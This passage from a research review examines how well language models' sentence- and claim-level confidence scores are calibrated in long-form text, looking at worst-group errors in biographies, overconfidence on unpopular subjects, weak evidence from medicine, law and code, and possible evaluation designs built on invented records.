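*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for long answers. Liu and Wu had Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people whose names came from questions typed into Google. They split the biographies into claims, scored each claim in three ways and corrected the scores with a logistic curve. They then measured calibration in 77 overlapping groups based on facts from Wikidata, such as the person's sex.

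For Llama's scores based on agreement among samples, the average squared calibration error after correction was 0.00022 over all claims and 0.058 in the worst group, about 263 times as high. The square roots of these errors give a typical gap between score and accuracy of about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 points in the worst group. When Liu and Wu added group membership to the logistic model, the gap in the worst group fell to about 8 points, and the Brier score over all claims improved from 0.152 to 0.143.

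The 24-point figure may be somewhat too high, because small groups give noisy estimates and chance probably inflated the largest error among the 77 groups. But noise can't explain most of it, since the same groups had much smaller errors after the second correction.

A guarantee of multicalibration can be weak for rare topics. The definition that Liu and Wu use allows each group a squared error of a constant $\alpha$ divided by the group's share of the data. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, a group with 10% of the claims may have a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and a group with 1% may have one of 32 points.

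Liu and Wu defined their groups by personal attributes, not by fame. The closest evidence on fame in long answers comes from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), which introduced the method of Cherian and colleagues mentioned earlier. It sorted biographies by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. With a single threshold for everyone, the share of filtered biographies that contained an error varied with page views. A threshold that adapted to the prompt kept that share close to its target. Like the test by Rubashevskii and colleagues, this one evaluated filters, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the scores were.

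Studies of other tasks suggest that confidence often fails to fall when a topic is unfamiliar. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), language models recommended products from a catalogue. The share of Mistral's recommendations that matched the catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for Amazon users whose target products were less popular, but its average confidence hardly changed. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) combined token probabilities with estimates of popularity to correct this kind of overconfidence in short answers. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Any correction fitted to labelled data would have produced part of that drop, and ordinary corrections also greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE). Adding popularity also improved decisions based on the scores.

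Researchers testing sentence scores could include the same check with little extra work. They already have the subject of each answer, so they could sort the answers by their subjects' page views, divide them into quarters, and report the calibration error for each quarter.

### Beyond biographies

The main tests of sentence and claim scores rely heavily on biographies and encyclopedia-style topics. These topics are convenient because a fact-checker can look them up and sentences about them tend to state separate facts. Zhang and colleagues leave law, healthcare, finance and code to future work. The LoVeC answers on stiff person syndrome and the *Daubert* ruling show what its scores look like in medicine and law, but two examples can't show how often sentences scored 0.9 are true in those fields.

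*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* reports that its claim scores tracked factual accuracy better on MedLFQA, a set of medical questions with long answers, than on biographies. By contrast, Band and colleagues found that when the model expressed its confidence in prose, calibration was about three times worse on biomedical questions than on trivia. Both studies used medical questions but differ in nearly everything else, including the models and what they measured, so they give little basis for predicting how well sentence scores would do in medicine.

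*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers code and reasoning broadly but gives each response only one label. The benchmark combines 17 datasets, including programming problems, mathematics, summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and tasks in which a model calls software tools. Li and colleagues labeled whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across such different tasks. They compared 16 methods of detecting errors and found that the results depended on the task and the model, especially for self-reported confidence. Their main metric is AUROC, which leaves calibration untested.

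Scores for smaller units are harder to test. A line of code may be correct only in combination with another line, and a failed test shows that the program is wrong but not where. A step in a proof can follow correctly from an earlier mistake, so before researchers can test a score for such a step, they have to decide whether the score refers to the step's conclusion or only to the inference. Wu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, had to rely on GPT-5 to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions.

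Tasks with computable answers, such as those Amit and colleagues use in SALT, avoid the problem of wrong labels. A program can also generate unlimited new problems, so a model cannot do well just by having seen the test during training. Researchers can change the difficulty and repeat an experiment thousands of times, at far lower cost than with human fact-checkers.

SALT leaves out most of what makes ordinary sentences hard to score. The information needed for an answer is in the prompt or can be calculated, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can detect when its memory of a birth year, for example, is unreliable. The test also includes no paraphrases, opinions, outdated sources or partly correct sentences.

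As a compromise, researchers could give a model invented records for people like Solvik and ask it for biographies. The answers would be ordinary prose, and because the researchers would already know every fact, they would only need to match sentences with facts, not search for evidence. If the records stayed in the prompt, this would mainly test how accurately the model reads and copies. If the model were instead trained on the records first, with some people appearing far more often than others, it would have to rely on memory, and researchers could directly test its calibration on rare subjects.
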